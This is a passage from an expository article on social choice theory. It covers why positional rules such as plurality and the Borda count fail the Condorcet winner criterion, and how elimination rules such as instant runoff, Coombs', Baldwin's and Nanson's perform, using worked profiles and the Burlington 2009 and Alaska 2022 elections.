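The guarantee that a Condorcet winner never finishes last also depends on equal steps. J. H. Smith showed in 1973 that no other positional rule guarantees this. As Brams and Fishburn state the theorem, if a list of points for three or more candidates isn't equivalent to the Borda count, there is a profile in which the Condorcet winner scores lower than every other candidate. Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976) showed in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle* that the Borda count is also the only positional rule that never elects a Condorcet loser.

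A short construction proves Smith's result for three candidates. Every positional rule can then be rescaled to the scores 1, s, 0, where s is between 0 and 1. Plurality has s = 0, the Borda count has s = 1/2 and veto has s = 1.

If s is less than 1/2, take L voters with each of the rankings y > x > z and z > x > y, and add t voters with x > y > z. The first two groups cancel out in x's contests, so x beats both y and z by t votes and is the Condorcet winner. The scores are

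- x: 2Ls + t
- y: L + ts
- z: L

Candidate x is last if 2Ls + t < L, which means t < L(1 − 2s). One extra voter (t = 1) is enough to make x the Condorcet winner, and since 1 − 2s is positive, any L above 1/(1 − 2s) then puts x last. Under plurality, L = 2 works, giving a profile of five voters. When s = 0.4, L = 6 works, and x has 5.8 points against 6.4 for y and 6 for z.

If s is greater than 1/2, take L voters with each of x > y > z, x > z > y, y > z > x and z > y > x, and again add t voters with x > y > z. The four equal groups cancel out in x's contests, so x again beats both rivals by t votes. The scores are

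- x: 2L + t
- y: L(1 + 2s) + ts
- z: L(1 + 2s)

Now x is last if t < L(2s − 1), which is possible because 2s − 1 is positive. Under veto, L = 2 and t = 1 give the nine-voter profile in which a majority's favourite came last.

In the first construction, almost everybody ranks x second. In the second, a little over half of the voters rank x first and the rest rank x last. Pairwise voting treats these two kinds of support alike, since a second place and an even mix of first and last places both win half of the comparisons. The first construction works when s is below 1/2 because the rule gives too few points for a second place, and the second works when s is above 1/2 because the rule gives too many. A second place is worth exactly the average of a first and a last only when s = 1/2, and then neither construction can work, because t would have to be negative.

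Reversing every ballot converts Smith's result into Fishburn and Gehrlein's. The Condorcet winner becomes the Condorcet loser, and the points 1, s, 0 become 1, 1 − s, 0 after rescaling. So if the rule with points 1, s, 0 puts a Condorcet winner last, the rule with points 1, 1 − s, 0 puts a Condorcet loser first on the reversed ballots. Reversal turns plurality (s = 0) into veto (s = 1) and vice versa, and leaves the Borda count (s = 1/2) unchanged. The same argument works with more than three candidates.

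Doi and Nakamura show how to extend a three-candidate failure to larger elections. If the points for the top three places in a four-candidate election are not evenly spaced, then those points, used as a three-candidate rule, elect the Condorcet loser, x, in some profile of x, y and z. When a fourth candidate, w, is added at the bottom of every ballot, x still outscores y and z but is no longer the Condorcet loser, because every voter prefers x to w.

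We can fix this by adding three groups of voters, each as large as the first. In these groups w is third, second and first respectively, and the six possible orders of x, y and z are equally common. The new ballots treat x, y and z alike, and across all four groups w is in each place equally often. So w has an average score and ties with x head to head. Since x outscores y and z, and w's score is average, x must be above average and still wins. One more ballot, w > z > y > x, breaks the tie and makes x the Condorcet loser. If the groups are large enough, this ballot cannot change the winner. When the first three entries in the list don't give a suitable three-candidate rule, other parts of the list do.

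These theorems allow the number of voters to vary. Okamoto and Sakai (2019), in *The Borda rule and the pairwise-majority-loser revisited*, show that they fail when the number is fixed at six and there are three candidates. Every positional rule then avoids electing the Condorcet loser, at least if a tie for first place doesn't count as electing it. A Condorcet loser among six voters loses each contest by at least 4 to 2, so it has at most four pairwise votes in total. That allows at most two first places, or one first and two second places, or four second places. None of these gives an above-average score for any s, so a Condorcet loser cannot win alone. But Okamoto and Sakai prove that every positional rule other than the Borda count can elect a Condorcet loser once the number of voters exceeds some threshold, which depends on the rule.

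The guarantee also doesn't mean that the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner whenever another positional rule does. In the five-voter profile, plurality elects A, the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count doesn't.

In *The Optimal Ranking Method is the Borda Count* (1985), Saari makes a broader claim for the Borda count, about the kinds of inconsistency a rule allows. Suppose nine people choose a drink. Four rank beer > wine > water, three rank water > wine > beer, and two rank wine > beer > water. Plurality puts wine last, although wine beats beer by 5 to 4 and water by 6 to 3. The Borda count can never put wine last when it beats both other drinks, however many people vote and however they rank the drinks.

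With three candidates, the three pairwise contests can turn out in 27 ways, since each can be a win, a loss or a tie, and the full election has 13 possible orders of finish, counting ties. This makes 27 × 13 = 351 combinations. Brams and Fishburn report that Saari later proved that every one of them occurs in some profile under any positional rule except the Borda count, which excludes some. For larger elections, Saari compared the rankings that a method gives for every subset of the candidates, and found that any combination of rankings possible under the Borda count is also possible under every other positional method. The theorem only compares which results are possible, so plurality could still do better in a particular profile.

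### Rules that are almost the Borda count

A rule with s = 0.4 is, on average, a good compromise between plurality and the Borda count. Doi and Nakamura quote calculations by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes for elections with three candidates, 101 voters and a Condorcet loser. In their model, plurality elects the Condorcet loser 4.7% of the time and veto 4.5%, while the rule with s = 0.4 does so 0.1% of the time. The probability falls steadily as s approaches 1/2 from either side.

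Doi and Nakamura compare positional rules by the sets of profiles in which they elect a Condorcet loser, alone or in a tie. One rule dominates another if its set of failures is a proper subset of the other's. The Borda count has no failures of this kind, so it dominates every other positional rule. Doi and Nakamura prove that there are no other cases of dominance, for any number of candidates. The rule with s = 0.4 therefore does not dominate plurality.

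Their constructions give the following two elections. In both, x is the Condorcet loser, losing to y and to z by a single vote each.

| Ranking | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| x > y > z | 1 | 0 |
| x > z > y | 2 | 15 |
| y > x > z | 0 | 3 |
| y > z > x | 2 | 13 |
| z > x > y | 0 | 3 |
| z > y > x | 2 | 3 |
| **All voters** | **7** | **37** |

In the first election, plurality elects x with three first places against two each for y and z. The rule with s = 0.4 gives x 3 points, y 3.2 and z 3.6, so it elects z rather than x, the Condorcet loser. In the second election, plurality elects y with 16 first places, one more than x. The rule with s = 0.4 instead elects x, with 17.4 points against 17.2 for each of the others. Six second places are enough to lift x past y, but 28 second places are not enough for z to win. The Borda count elects z, the Condorcet winner, in both elections.

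Moving s closer to 1/2 makes such profiles rarer but never eliminates them. For s = 0.49, the same construction gives a 217-voter election in which x, the Condorcet loser, wins with 107.94 points against 107.92 for z and 107.47 for y. Plurality would elect y. Reversing all the ballots extends the theorem to Condorcet winners who finish last. Apart from the Borda count, no positional rule avoids this result in every profile where some other rule does and also in additional profiles.

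## Why no positional rule satisfies the criterion

The Borda count never ranks a Condorcet winner last, but no positional rule, including Borda, always ranks that candidate first. Each counterexample so far applies to one rule or a narrow range of rules. Condorcet found a single profile that is a counterexample for almost all positional rules, and later authors covered the rest.

### Condorcet's 81 voters

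The profile comes from the *Essai* of 1785.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A > B > C |
| 1 | A > C > B |
| 29 | B > A > C |
| 10 | B > C > A |
| 10 | C > A > B |
| 1 | C > B > A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. Positional rules instead score each candidate by how many voters rank them in each place.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 31 | 39 | 11 |
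| **B** | 39 | 31 | 11 |
| **C** | 11 | 11 | 59 |

A and B have equally many third places, while B has eight more first places and eight fewer second places. If a first place is worth s₁ points and a second place s₂, then

B's score − A's score = 8 × (s₁ − s₂).

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Condorcet saw that A can therefore win outright only if a second place earns more points than a first. No positional rule allows that. B wins by 39 to 31 under plurality and by 109 to 101 under the Borda count.

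Veto is the only exception, and a partial one, because it gives the same points for first and second place. A and B therefore tie with 70 points each, and C has 22. Veto still fails the criterion, though a supporter could reply that a tie-break might favour A.

The smallest profile that gives the same results as the 81-voter example under pairwise voting, plurality, the Borda count and veto has nine voters. Weber (2002) found it in *How many voters are needed for paradoxes?* using integer programming, a method for finding the smallest whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. The voters are 3 A>B>C, 2 B>A>C, 2 B>C>A and 2 C>A>B. A beats each rival by 5 to 4. B has four first places to A's three, and each has two last places, so B leads A by s₁ − s₂.

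### A profile that defeats every positional rule

To beat A under veto as well, B needs fewer last places than A. Brams and Fishburn give a seven-voter profile in which this is B's only advantage. With the candidates renamed to match Condorcet's, the votes are 3 A>B>C, 2 B>C>A, 1 B>A>C and 1 C>A>B. A beats each rival by 4 to 3. A and B have three first places each, but A has two last places and B has one, so B's score exceeds A's by s₂ − s₃. B therefore wins under veto and the Borda count, and ties with A under plurality.

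Combining the nine voters with the seven removes both exceptions. B's two leads add up to s₁ − s₃, which is positive under every positional rule, while A still beats each rival, now by 9 to 7. Adding one voter who ranks them B>A>C gives a 17-voter profile from Peter Fishburn's book *The Theory of Social Choice* (1973).

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A > B > C |
| 3 | C > A > B |
| 4 | B > A > C |
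| 4 | B > C > A |

A beats B by 9 to 8 and C by 10 to 7. With points of 1, s and 0 for the three places, the scores are

- A: 6 + 7s
- B: 8 + 6s
- C: 3 + 4s

B finishes 2 − s points ahead of A, a lead of 2 points under plurality, 1.5 under the Borda count on this scale, and 1 under veto. Since s cannot exceed 1, B always wins.

This result is stronger than a separate counterexample for each rule, because no choice of points, even one made after reading all 17 ballots, would make A win or tie. In any such example, however, A's two majorities cannot both exceed two thirds, because the Borda count and plurality would then elect A.

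### More than three candidates

Adding a fourth candidate, D, at the bottom of all 17 ballots does not quite extend the result to four candidates, because every voter then ranks A, B and C in the top three places and veto produces a three-way tie. For every positional rule to fail, a four-candidate profile must give some candidate an advantage over the Condorcet winner at each point in the ranking.

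To make this exact, let T₁ be the number of voters who rank a candidate first, T₂ the number who rank it in the top two, and so on. For any candidates X and Y and any list of points,

Y's score − X's score = (s₁ − s₂) × (Y's T₁ − X's T₁) + (s₂ − s₃) × (Y's T₂ − X's T₂) + …,

with one term for each of the m − 1 steps between neighbouring places. A positional rule has no negative steps and at least one positive step. Y therefore outscores X under every positional rule if Y has the larger count at every cut-off. In the 17-voter profile, B is ahead of A by 8 to 6 in first places and by 14 to 13 in places among the top two.

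According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theorem in Fishburn's *Paradoxes of voting* (1974) states that for any number m of candidates, where m is three or more, there is a profile in which at least m − 2 candidates outscore the Condorcet winner under every positional rule. The following profile is an example with four candidates.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | X > Y > Z > W |
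| 3 | X > Z > Y > W |
| 3 | Y > X > Z > W |
| 3 | Z > X > Y > W |
| 3 | Y > W > X > Z |
| 3 | Z > W > X > Y |
| 2 | Y > Z > W > X |
| 2 | Z > Y > W > X |

X beats each of the other three by 12 to 10. But Y and Z are each ahead of X at every cut-off.

| | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| **Y** | 8 | 13 | 19 |
| **Z** | 8 | 13 | 19 |
| **W** | 0 | 6 | 10 |

X therefore finishes behind both Y and Z whatever the points are. The number m − 2 cannot be raised to m − 1, because the Condorcet winner would then finish last under every positional rule, and the Borda count never places a Condorcet winner last.

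Fishburn named the phenomenon "Condorcet's other paradox" to distinguish it from majority cycles. In the same paper, he used randomly generated profiles to estimate how often it occurs and concluded that its extreme forms are very unlikely in practice.

### Reinforcement

Such profiles exist for every positional rule because all positional rules have a property called reinforcement, which no rule that satisfies the criterion can have.

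Suppose that voters in two districts rank the same candidates. A rule has reinforcement if, whenever the two districts share at least one winner, the winners in the combined electorate are exactly the shared winners. Positional rules have this property because a candidate's score in the combined electorate is the sum of their scores in the two districts. A candidate who wins in both districts therefore has the highest total, and any candidate who loses in either district has a lower total.

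J. H. Smith and H. P. Young proved in the 1970s that the converse also holds, with small qualifications. A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike satisfies reinforcement exactly when it is a compound scoring rule. Such a rule elects the candidate who scores highest under one list of points, but it may use a second list to break ties, a third to break any ties that remain, and so on. William Zwicker sets out this result in a chapter of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (2016), edited by Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues.

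An extra condition, continuity, excludes the tie-breaking lists. It requires that if one group of voters elects X alone, then enough copies of that group will still elect X alone after some other fixed group joins them. The Borda count with plurality as a tie-breaker violates this condition. If two voters rank A>B>C and one ranks B>C>A, A and B tie with four Borda points each, and A wins the tie-break by two first places to one. A million copies of these three voters also elect A. But if a single voter who ranks B>A>C joins them, B has one more Borda point than A and wins.

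Continuity leaves only rules with a single list of points. Brams and Fishburn mention two further conditions in Young's theorem. Monotonicity requires that moving a winner up in a ranking never harms it, so a lower place cannot earn more points than a higher one. The other condition excludes the rule that gives every place the same points, under which all candidates always tie. A rule that satisfies reinforcement and these other conditions must therefore be positional, so it cannot satisfy the Condorcet winner criterion.

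### The two-district proof

Dropping equal treatment or continuity doesn't help, because reinforcement and the criterion conflict even without them. Zwicker's proof uses two small districts.

| Ranking | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 2 | 1 |
| B > C > A | 2 | 0 |
| C > A > B | 2 | 0 |
| B > A > C | 0 | 2 |
| **All voters** | **6** | **3** |

Suppose a rule satisfies both the criterion and reinforcement. In the first district, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4 to 2. There is no Condorcet winner, so the criterion allows any result, but the rule must elect somebody.

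Suppose first that B wins in the first district, alone or in a tie. In the second district, two of the three voters rank B first, so B is the Condorcet winner and wins alone. B is then the only candidate who wins in both districts, so reinforcement requires the combined electorate to elect B alone. But the nine voters together form Weber's small version of Condorcet's profile, in which A beats both rivals by 5 to 4. The Condorcet criterion therefore requires A to win, which contradicts the election of B alone.

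The other cases differ only in the candidates' names in the second district. If the first district elects A, the second has one voter with C>A>B and two with A>C>B. The second district then elects A, but C is the Condorcet winner of the combined electorate. If the first district elects C, the second has one voter with B>C>A and two with C>B>A. The second district then elects C, but B is the Condorcet winner overall. Whatever the rule does with the cycle, it breaks one of the two requirements.

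When there are more candidates, the extra ones go at the bottom of every ballot. The same proof works if the rule never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate. Without that assumption, the rule might elect an extra candidate, D, in the first district, although all six voters there rank D below A, B and C. The second district can then have two voters with D>A>C>B and one with A>C>B>D, with any further candidates ranked last on all three ballots. D beats every rival there by at least 2 to 1. In the combined electorate, A beats B by 7 to 2, C by 5 to 4, D by 7 to 2 and every further candidate, so the same contradiction appears.

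### What a cycle does to each count

In the three-voter cycle, one voter each ranks the candidates A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three ballots, so a rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally must declare a three-way tie. If the rule also has reinforcement, adding this cycle to any three-candidate electorate cannot change the winners, because every winner in that electorate is also a winner in the cycle. Under a positional rule, the winners stay the same because the three voters together give each candidate s₁ + s₂ + s₃ points.

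In the pairwise contests, however, the cycle adds one vote to A's margin over B, one to B's margin over C and one to C's margin over A. In a close election this is enough to create a new Condorcet winner.

Five voters are enough to show this. If one voter ranks A>B>C and another ranks B>A>C, A and B tie in their pairwise contest and under every positional rule. Adding the three-voter cycle (A>B>C, B>C>A, C>A>B) gives A and B two first places, two second places and one last place each, so they still tie under every positional rule. But A now beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner, and no positional rule elects A alone.

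Condorcet's 81 ballots contain cycles of this kind too, and Saari argues that they should cancel out and leave B as the rightful winner.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, credit Young and Levenglick (1978) with pointing out that the criterion clashes with reinforcement. They also show a way around the clash for groups willing to choose by lottery. They propose choosing a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the candidates against which no single candidate would have a positive expected margin. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate gets a probability of 1. The rule also satisfies a version of reinforcement for lotteries: any lottery that both districts choose must be among those that the combined electorate chooses.

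Zwicker's two districts are not a counterexample to this rule. In the first, the maximal lottery gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. In the second, it selects B with certainty. No lottery is selected in both districts, so the condition does not restrict the result for the combined electorate, and the rule can elect A. An ordinary rule must produce either a single winner or a tie in the first district, and a tie makes B a winner in both districts.

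### Single-peaked preferences

Zwicker's proof relies on a majority cycle, which cannot occur when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences over the same line. The proof therefore does not rule out a positional rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, the median voter's favourite, in such elections.

Berga, Correa-Lopera and Moreno (2019), in *Condorcet consistent scoring rules and single-peakedness*, found that this works only for very small committees. They considered every odd number of voters from three upwards and every positional rule for three or more candidates. Their test is weaker than the criterion, since a rule passes even if the Condorcet winner only ties for first. The table gives the rules that pass, with the points rescaled to 1 for first place and 0 for last.

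| Voters | Candidates | Rules that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Second place earns at most 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 | Second place earns at most 1/2 |
| 3 | 5 or more | All middle places earn the same, at most 1/2 |
| 5 | 3 | Second place earns exactly 1/3 |
| 5 | 4 or more | None |
| 7 or more | 3 or more | None |

Plurality satisfies the criterion when there are three voters. The Borda count satisfies it with three voters and three candidates, but not with three voters and four candidates, because a second place is then worth 2/3 of a first place.

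Berga and colleagues use two kinds of profile that show why the three-candidate case becomes harder as the committee grows. In both, A, B and C lie in that order on the line, n is the number of voters, and s is the number of points for second place.

In the first profile, (n + 1)/2 voters rank A>B>C and (n − 1)/2 rank B>C>A. A has a bare majority of the first places and is the Condorcet winner, but B is second on all of A's ballots. A's score is (n + 1)/2, and B's is (n − 1)/2 + s(n + 1)/2, so A stays level or ahead only if

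s ≤ 2/(n + 1).

The second profile has (n − 1)/2 voters with A>B>C, one with B>C>A and (n − 1)/2 with C>B>A. B is the median voter's favourite and the Condorcet winner, but has only one first place. B's score is 1 + s(n − 1), and C's is (n − 1)/2 + s, so B stays level or ahead only if

s ≥ (n − 3)/(2(n − 2)).

One profile sets an upper limit on s, the score for second place, and the other sets a lower limit. With three voters, s can be anything from 0 to 1/2. With five, both limits equal 1/3. With seven, s would have to be at least 2/5 and at most 1/4, which is impossible. The limits move further apart as the number of voters grows, and with 101 voters, s would have to be at least 0.49 and at most 0.02.

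With four candidates, every positional rule fails on some profile of five voters. Suppose two voters rank A>B>C>D, one ranks B>C>D>A and two rank C>D>B>A. This profile is single-peaked along the line A, B, C, D, and B beats each other candidate by 3 to 2. But C has two first places and one second place, while B has one first place and two second places, and both have two third places. C therefore outscores B unless a second place is worth as much as a first. A rule with equal points for first and second place fails on the first kind of profile, with D added after C in each ranking. Three of the five voters rank A first, but B is in the top two on every ballot and wins with 5 points to A's 3.

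Most of the remaining successes disappear if the Condorcet winner must win without a tie. With five voters and three candidates, s would have to be both above and below 1/3. With three voters and four candidates, suppose the rankings are B>A>C>D, C>B>D>A and D>C>B>A. C is the median voter's favourite and beats every rival by 2 to 1. But B and C each have one first place, one second place and one third place, so every positional rule gives them the same score. Adding more candidates at the right-hand end of the line and the bottom of each ballot preserves the tie.

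The only remaining case is three voters choosing among three candidates. If s is 0, as under plurality, three voters with different favourites produce a three-way tie. If s is 1/2, as under the Borda count, two voters with A>B>C and one with B>C>A produce a tie between A and B. If s is strictly between 0 and 1/2, the Condorcet winner always wins outright, so a committee of this size with single-peaked preferences could safely use points of 3, 1 and 0.

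## Rules that eliminate candidates in rounds

A positional rule decides an election with a single count. An elimination rule removes one or more low-scoring candidates, recounts the ballots as if only the remaining candidates had stood, and repeats this until one candidate is left. Voters need to vote only once, because their rankings show how they would vote in every later round. *Methods of the Second Class*, part of an 1882 paper by the Melbourne mathematician Edward Nanson, credits this observation to Condorcet. Borda also asked voters for full rankings, but counted them only once.

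Eliminating a candidate doesn't change how any ballot orders the rest, so a Condorcet winner still beats each remaining opponent head to head and will win a two-candidate final if they reach it. An elimination rule can therefore fail the criterion only by removing the Condorcet winner before the final. Whether this can happen depends on the score used to decide who is eliminated.

### Instant runoff and plurality with runoff

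Instant runoff removes the candidate with the fewest first places in each round. The count usually stops once a candidate has more than half of the first places. This doesn't affect the result, since that candidate would survive every later round. The rule is also called the alternative vote and, in Nanson's paper, Ware's method. Australia uses it to elect its House of Representatives.

| Voters | Ranking |
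|---|---|
| 35 | A > B > C |
| 34 | C > B > A |
| 31 | B > C > A |

Head to head, B beats A by 65 to 35 and C by 66 to 34, so B is the Condorcet winner. But instant runoff eliminates B first, because B has the fewest first-place votes. B's 31 votes pass to C, who then beats A by 65 to 35 and wins without being compared head to head with B.

Instant runoff can eliminate a Condorcet winner even when preferences are single-peaked, as they are here, with B between A and C. The candidates on either side can take so many first-place votes that the one in the middle is eliminated, an effect often called the centre squeeze.

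B's majorities are almost as large as a Condorcet winner can have and still be eliminated in a three-candidate race. If more than two thirds of voters had preferred B to each rival, which guarantees a win under plurality, B would have had too many first places to be eliminated. With m candidates, majorities of more than (m − 1)/m protect a Condorcet winner in every round. A Condorcet winner with more than a third of the first places is also safe, whatever the size of its majorities, because nobody with that many can have the fewest among three or more candidates. Without such support, even a popular compromise can be eliminated immediately. If three voters each rank a different candidate first and all rank X second, X beats each rival by 2 to 1 but is eliminated in the first round because it has no first places.

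Plurality with runoff keeps the two candidates with the most first places and holds a final between them. France elects its president this way, with voters returning to the polls for the final. With three candidates and unchanged preferences, the rule gives the same result as instant runoff, so it also elects C in the example above. Nanson showed that it can fail to elect the Condorcet winner, using an example with 12 voters: 5 rank A>C>B, 4 rank B>C>A and 3 rank C>B>A. C beats A by 7 to 5 and B by 8 to 4, but is eliminated, and B wins the final against A. MacIver's *Some more small elections* gives an example with only five voters: two rank A>B>C, one ranks B>A>C and two rank C>B>A. B beats both rivals by 3 to 2 but is eliminated with only one first place. Neither plurality with runoff nor instant runoff can elect a Condorcet loser, because that candidate would lose any final.

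In the four-candidate example, instant runoff eliminates D, who has no first-place votes, and then C, who has 6. B beats A in the final by 13 to 8. Plurality with runoff also elects B, because it holds the same final right after the first count. Both rules avoid electing A, the Condorcet loser, who wins under plurality, but they fail to elect C, the Condorcet winner.

Nanson considered instant runoff much more trustworthy than the French system when there are more than three candidates, but it doesn't do better in every profile. X is the Condorcet winner in both of the following elections.

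| First election | Second election |
|---|---|
| 7 A > X > B > D | 8 A > X > B > D |
| 6 B > X > A > D | 6 X > B > A > D |
| 5 X > A > B > D | 5 B > X > A > D |
| 3 D > X > A > B | 4 D > B > X > A |

In the first election, X has the third-most first places and misses the two-candidate final, which A wins. Under instant runoff, D's three votes transfer to X, who then has 8, more than A or B, and goes on to win. In the second election, X starts in second place, reaches the two-candidate final and beats A by 15 to 8. Under instant runoff, D's four votes transfer to B, leaving X with the fewest first places, so X is eliminated and B wins.

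Transfers can also make a candidate lose because of extra support. Felsenthal gives a profile of 17 voters. Four rank B>A>C, four rank C>A>B and three rank A>B>C, while each of the other three possible rankings has two voters. A beats each rival by 9 to 8 but has only 5 first places, while B and C have 6 each. Both rules remove A, and B then beats C. If the two voters with C>B>A move B up to first place, both rules remove C instead, and A beats B by 9 to 8. B loses because it gained first places, so both rules violate monotonicity.

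### Burlington and Alaska

In March 2009, Burlington, Vermont, used instant runoff to elect its mayor. Kurt Wright, a Republican, had 2,951 first-choice votes, Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent, had 2,585, and Andy Montroll, a Democrat, had 2,063. After the weaker candidates were eliminated, Wright had 3,294 votes, Kiss 2,981 and Montroll 2,554. Montroll was therefore eliminated next, and Kiss beat Wright in the final round by 4,313 to 4,061.

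The ballots show that Montroll was the Condorcet winner. He beat Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,664, and beat the others by wider margins. (Published counts differ by a few votes.) The totals vary between contests because many voters did not rank every candidate. A ballot counts for a ranked candidate against an unranked one, but not in a contest between two unranked candidates.

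Plurality would have elected Wright, who loses to both Kiss and Montroll. Felsenthal cites the election as a real case of the monotonicity failure. If enough of Wright's supporters had switched to Kiss, Wright would have been eliminated before Montroll, and Kiss would have faced Montroll instead and lost. In 2010 Burlington switched from instant runoff to plurality with runoff. That rule would not have helped Montroll on the 2009 ballots, because Wright and Kiss had the most first choices.

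Alaska used instant runoff in August 2022 to fill its vacant seat in the US House of Representatives. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. The table below divides the ballots by first and second choice, leaving out write-in candidates.

| First choice | Second choice Peltola | Second choice Palin | Second choice Begich | No second choice | Total |
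|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | – | 4,645 | 47,407 | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 3,652 | – | 34,049 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | 15,467 | 27,053 | – | 11,290 | 53,810 |

Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated. His supporters gave 27,053 votes to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, so Peltola won by 91,266 to 86,026. But Begich would have beaten either of them head to head. Against Peltola, he would have had his own 53,810 votes plus those of the 34,049 Palin voters who ranked him second, and won by 87,859 to 79,451. Against Palin, he would have won by 101,217 to 63,618. He was therefore the Condorcet winner, with only 28.5% of the first choices.

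Palin changed the outcome even though she lost to both of the others head to head. Without her, and with the same preferences between Begich and Peltola, Begich would have won. The criterion applies to the rankings that voters submit, so this result doesn't depend on whether the voters who gave no second choice had one in mind, though stating one could have changed the pairwise results.

### Coombs' rule

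In each round, Coombs' rule removes the candidate with the most last places. In the version Felsenthal describes, a candidate wins as soon as they have more than half of the first places. In the version MacIver uses, the eliminations continue until one candidate is left.

The stopping rule matters under Coombs' rule, unlike under instant runoff. Suppose one voter ranks A>C>B, two rank B>A>C, two rank B>C>A and two rank C>A>B. B has four of the seven first places, so the version with the stopping rule elects B immediately. The version without it removes B, who has three last places against two each for A and C, and C then beats A by 4 to 3. Without the stopping rule, Coombs' rule therefore fails even the majority criterion.

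With the stopping rule, it satisfies the majority criterion but still fails the Condorcet winner criterion. Felsenthal's example has four candidates and 33 voters, but three candidates and 13 voters are enough to show the failure.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > B > C |
| 3 | A > C > B |
| 1 | B > A > C |
| 3 | B > C > A |
| 1 | C > A > B |
| 2 | C > B > A |

A beats each rival by 7 to 6 and is the Condorcet winner. A has 6 first places, one short of a majority, so the count continues. Coombs' rule then removes the candidate with the most last places, which is A, with 5 against 4 each for B and C. B beats C by 7 to 6 and wins. A also has the most first places, but the rule does not consider them when deciding whom to remove.

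Coombs' rule does better when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. Only the candidates at the two ends of the line can then be ranked last, so a Condorcet winner between them cannot be eliminated. If the Condorcet winner is at one end, more than half of the voters rank it first and the candidate at the other end last, so that other candidate is eliminated. The remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so the same argument applies in the next round. Both versions therefore elect the Condorcet winner in such elections, whereas instant runoff may not.

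The preferences in the four-candidate example are not single-peaked, but Coombs' rule still elects C. It first eliminates A, whom 13 of the 21 voters rank last. C then has 11 first places, a majority, and wins. Without the stopping rule, Coombs' rule would eliminate D next, and C would then beat B.

### Baldwin's and Nanson's rules

Removing candidates by their Borda scores avoids the risk of eliminating the Condorcet winner. Baldwin's rule removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round. Nanson's rule removes every candidate whose score is at or below average. Some sources use Nanson's name for a rule that removes only those strictly below average, which Goto and Nakada call the strict Nanson rule. Under all three rules, the scores must be recalculated each round so that a candidate earns points only for the remaining candidates ranked below it.

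A Condorcet winner has an above-average Borda score because it gets more than half of the votes in every pairwise contest. It remains the Condorcet winner as other candidates are eliminated, so its score is above average in every round. Nanson's rule and the strict version never remove a candidate with an above-average score. Baldwin's rule doesn't either, because the lowest score cannot be above average. While any rivals remain, at least one must be below average, so each round removes at least one rival until only the Condorcet winner is left.

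In his 1882 paper, Nanson gave the proof for three candidates in the part titled *Method Proposed* and for any number in *Cases of More than Three Candidates*. He expected each round to remove about half of the candidates, so eight candidates would typically need no more than three counts.

The table below gives the centred Borda scores in the four-candidate example as candidates leave.

| Candidates remaining | A | B | C | D |
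|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | −15 | 25 | 13 | −23 |
| A, B, C | −10 | 4 | 6 | – |
| B, C | – | −1 | 1 | – |

Baldwin's rule removes D, then A, then B. Nanson's rule removes A and D together and then B, so it skips the middle row. Both elect C. B leads the first count because of a 21-vote margin over D, and loses that advantage when D is removed. Instant runoff also removes D first, but then removes C instead of A because C has fewer first places.

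*Cases of More than Three Candidates* also proves the stronger result that if every candidate in one group beats every candidate outside it, Nanson's rule elects a member of that group, even if a majority cycle within the group leaves no Condorcet winner. Members of the group get half of the votes on average in contests with each other and more than half in contests against outsiders. The group's average score is therefore above the overall average, so at least one member must survive each round. The same holds for Baldwin's rule, because if only one member of the group is left, that member beats all the remaining outsiders and is the Condorcet winner among the candidates still in the race.

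If there is no Condorcet winner, Baldwin's and Nanson's rules can disagree. Suppose 5 voters rank A>B>C, 2 rank B>C>A and 4 rank C>A>B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Borda scores are 14 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C, with an average of 11. Nanson's rule removes both B and C and elects A. Baldwin's rule removes only B, and C then beats A by 6 to 5.

This profile also shows that Baldwin's rule is not monotonic. Suppose that two of the five voters with A>B>C had instead ranked B>A>C. The scores would have been 12 for A, 11 for B and 10 for C, so C would have been eliminated and A would have beaten B by 7 to 4. Raising A to first on those two ballots restores the original profile, in which A loses to C. Felsenthal rejects Nanson's rule because it can fail in the same way. Neither rule can fail this way when the winner is the Condorcet winner, who remains so after moving up and therefore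 still wins.

Whether a rule removes candidates with exactly the average Borda score matters only for weaker versions of the criterion. If one voter ranks X>Y>Z and another ranks Y>Z>X, X ties with both rivals and Y beats Z, so X and Y are both weak Condorcet winners. X has exactly the average score, so Nanson's rule removes X and Z and elects Y. Baldwin's rule and the strict Nanson rule remove only Z, and X and Y tie.

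### Why the scores must be Borda scores

Instant runoff, Coombs' rule and Baldwin's rule all remove the candidate with the lowest positional score. Instant runoff uses plurality scores, Coombs' rule uses veto scores and Baldwin's rule uses Borda scores. According to Goto and Nakada, J. H. Smith proved in 1973 that only Borda scores guarantee that this kind of elimination elects a Condorcet winner.

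Every positional rule other than the Borda count puts the Condorcet winner last in some profile with three or more candidates. An elimination rule that uses such a rule's points removes the Condorcet winner in the first round of that election. This happens even with points of 1, 0.4 and 0, which are close to the Borda count's 1, 0.5 and 0.

The rule must use Borda scores in every round with three or more candidates, not only the first, to guarantee that it never eliminates a Condorcet winner, because an election may begin with three candidates or any larger number. With two candidates, any positional rule that gives more points for first place than for second elects the majority winner.

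### Which Borda eliminations satisfy the criterion

Smith's theorem concerns which scores to use. Goto and Nakada ask how many candidates a rule can remove on the basis of their Borda scores. They consider rules that meet four conditions in each round:

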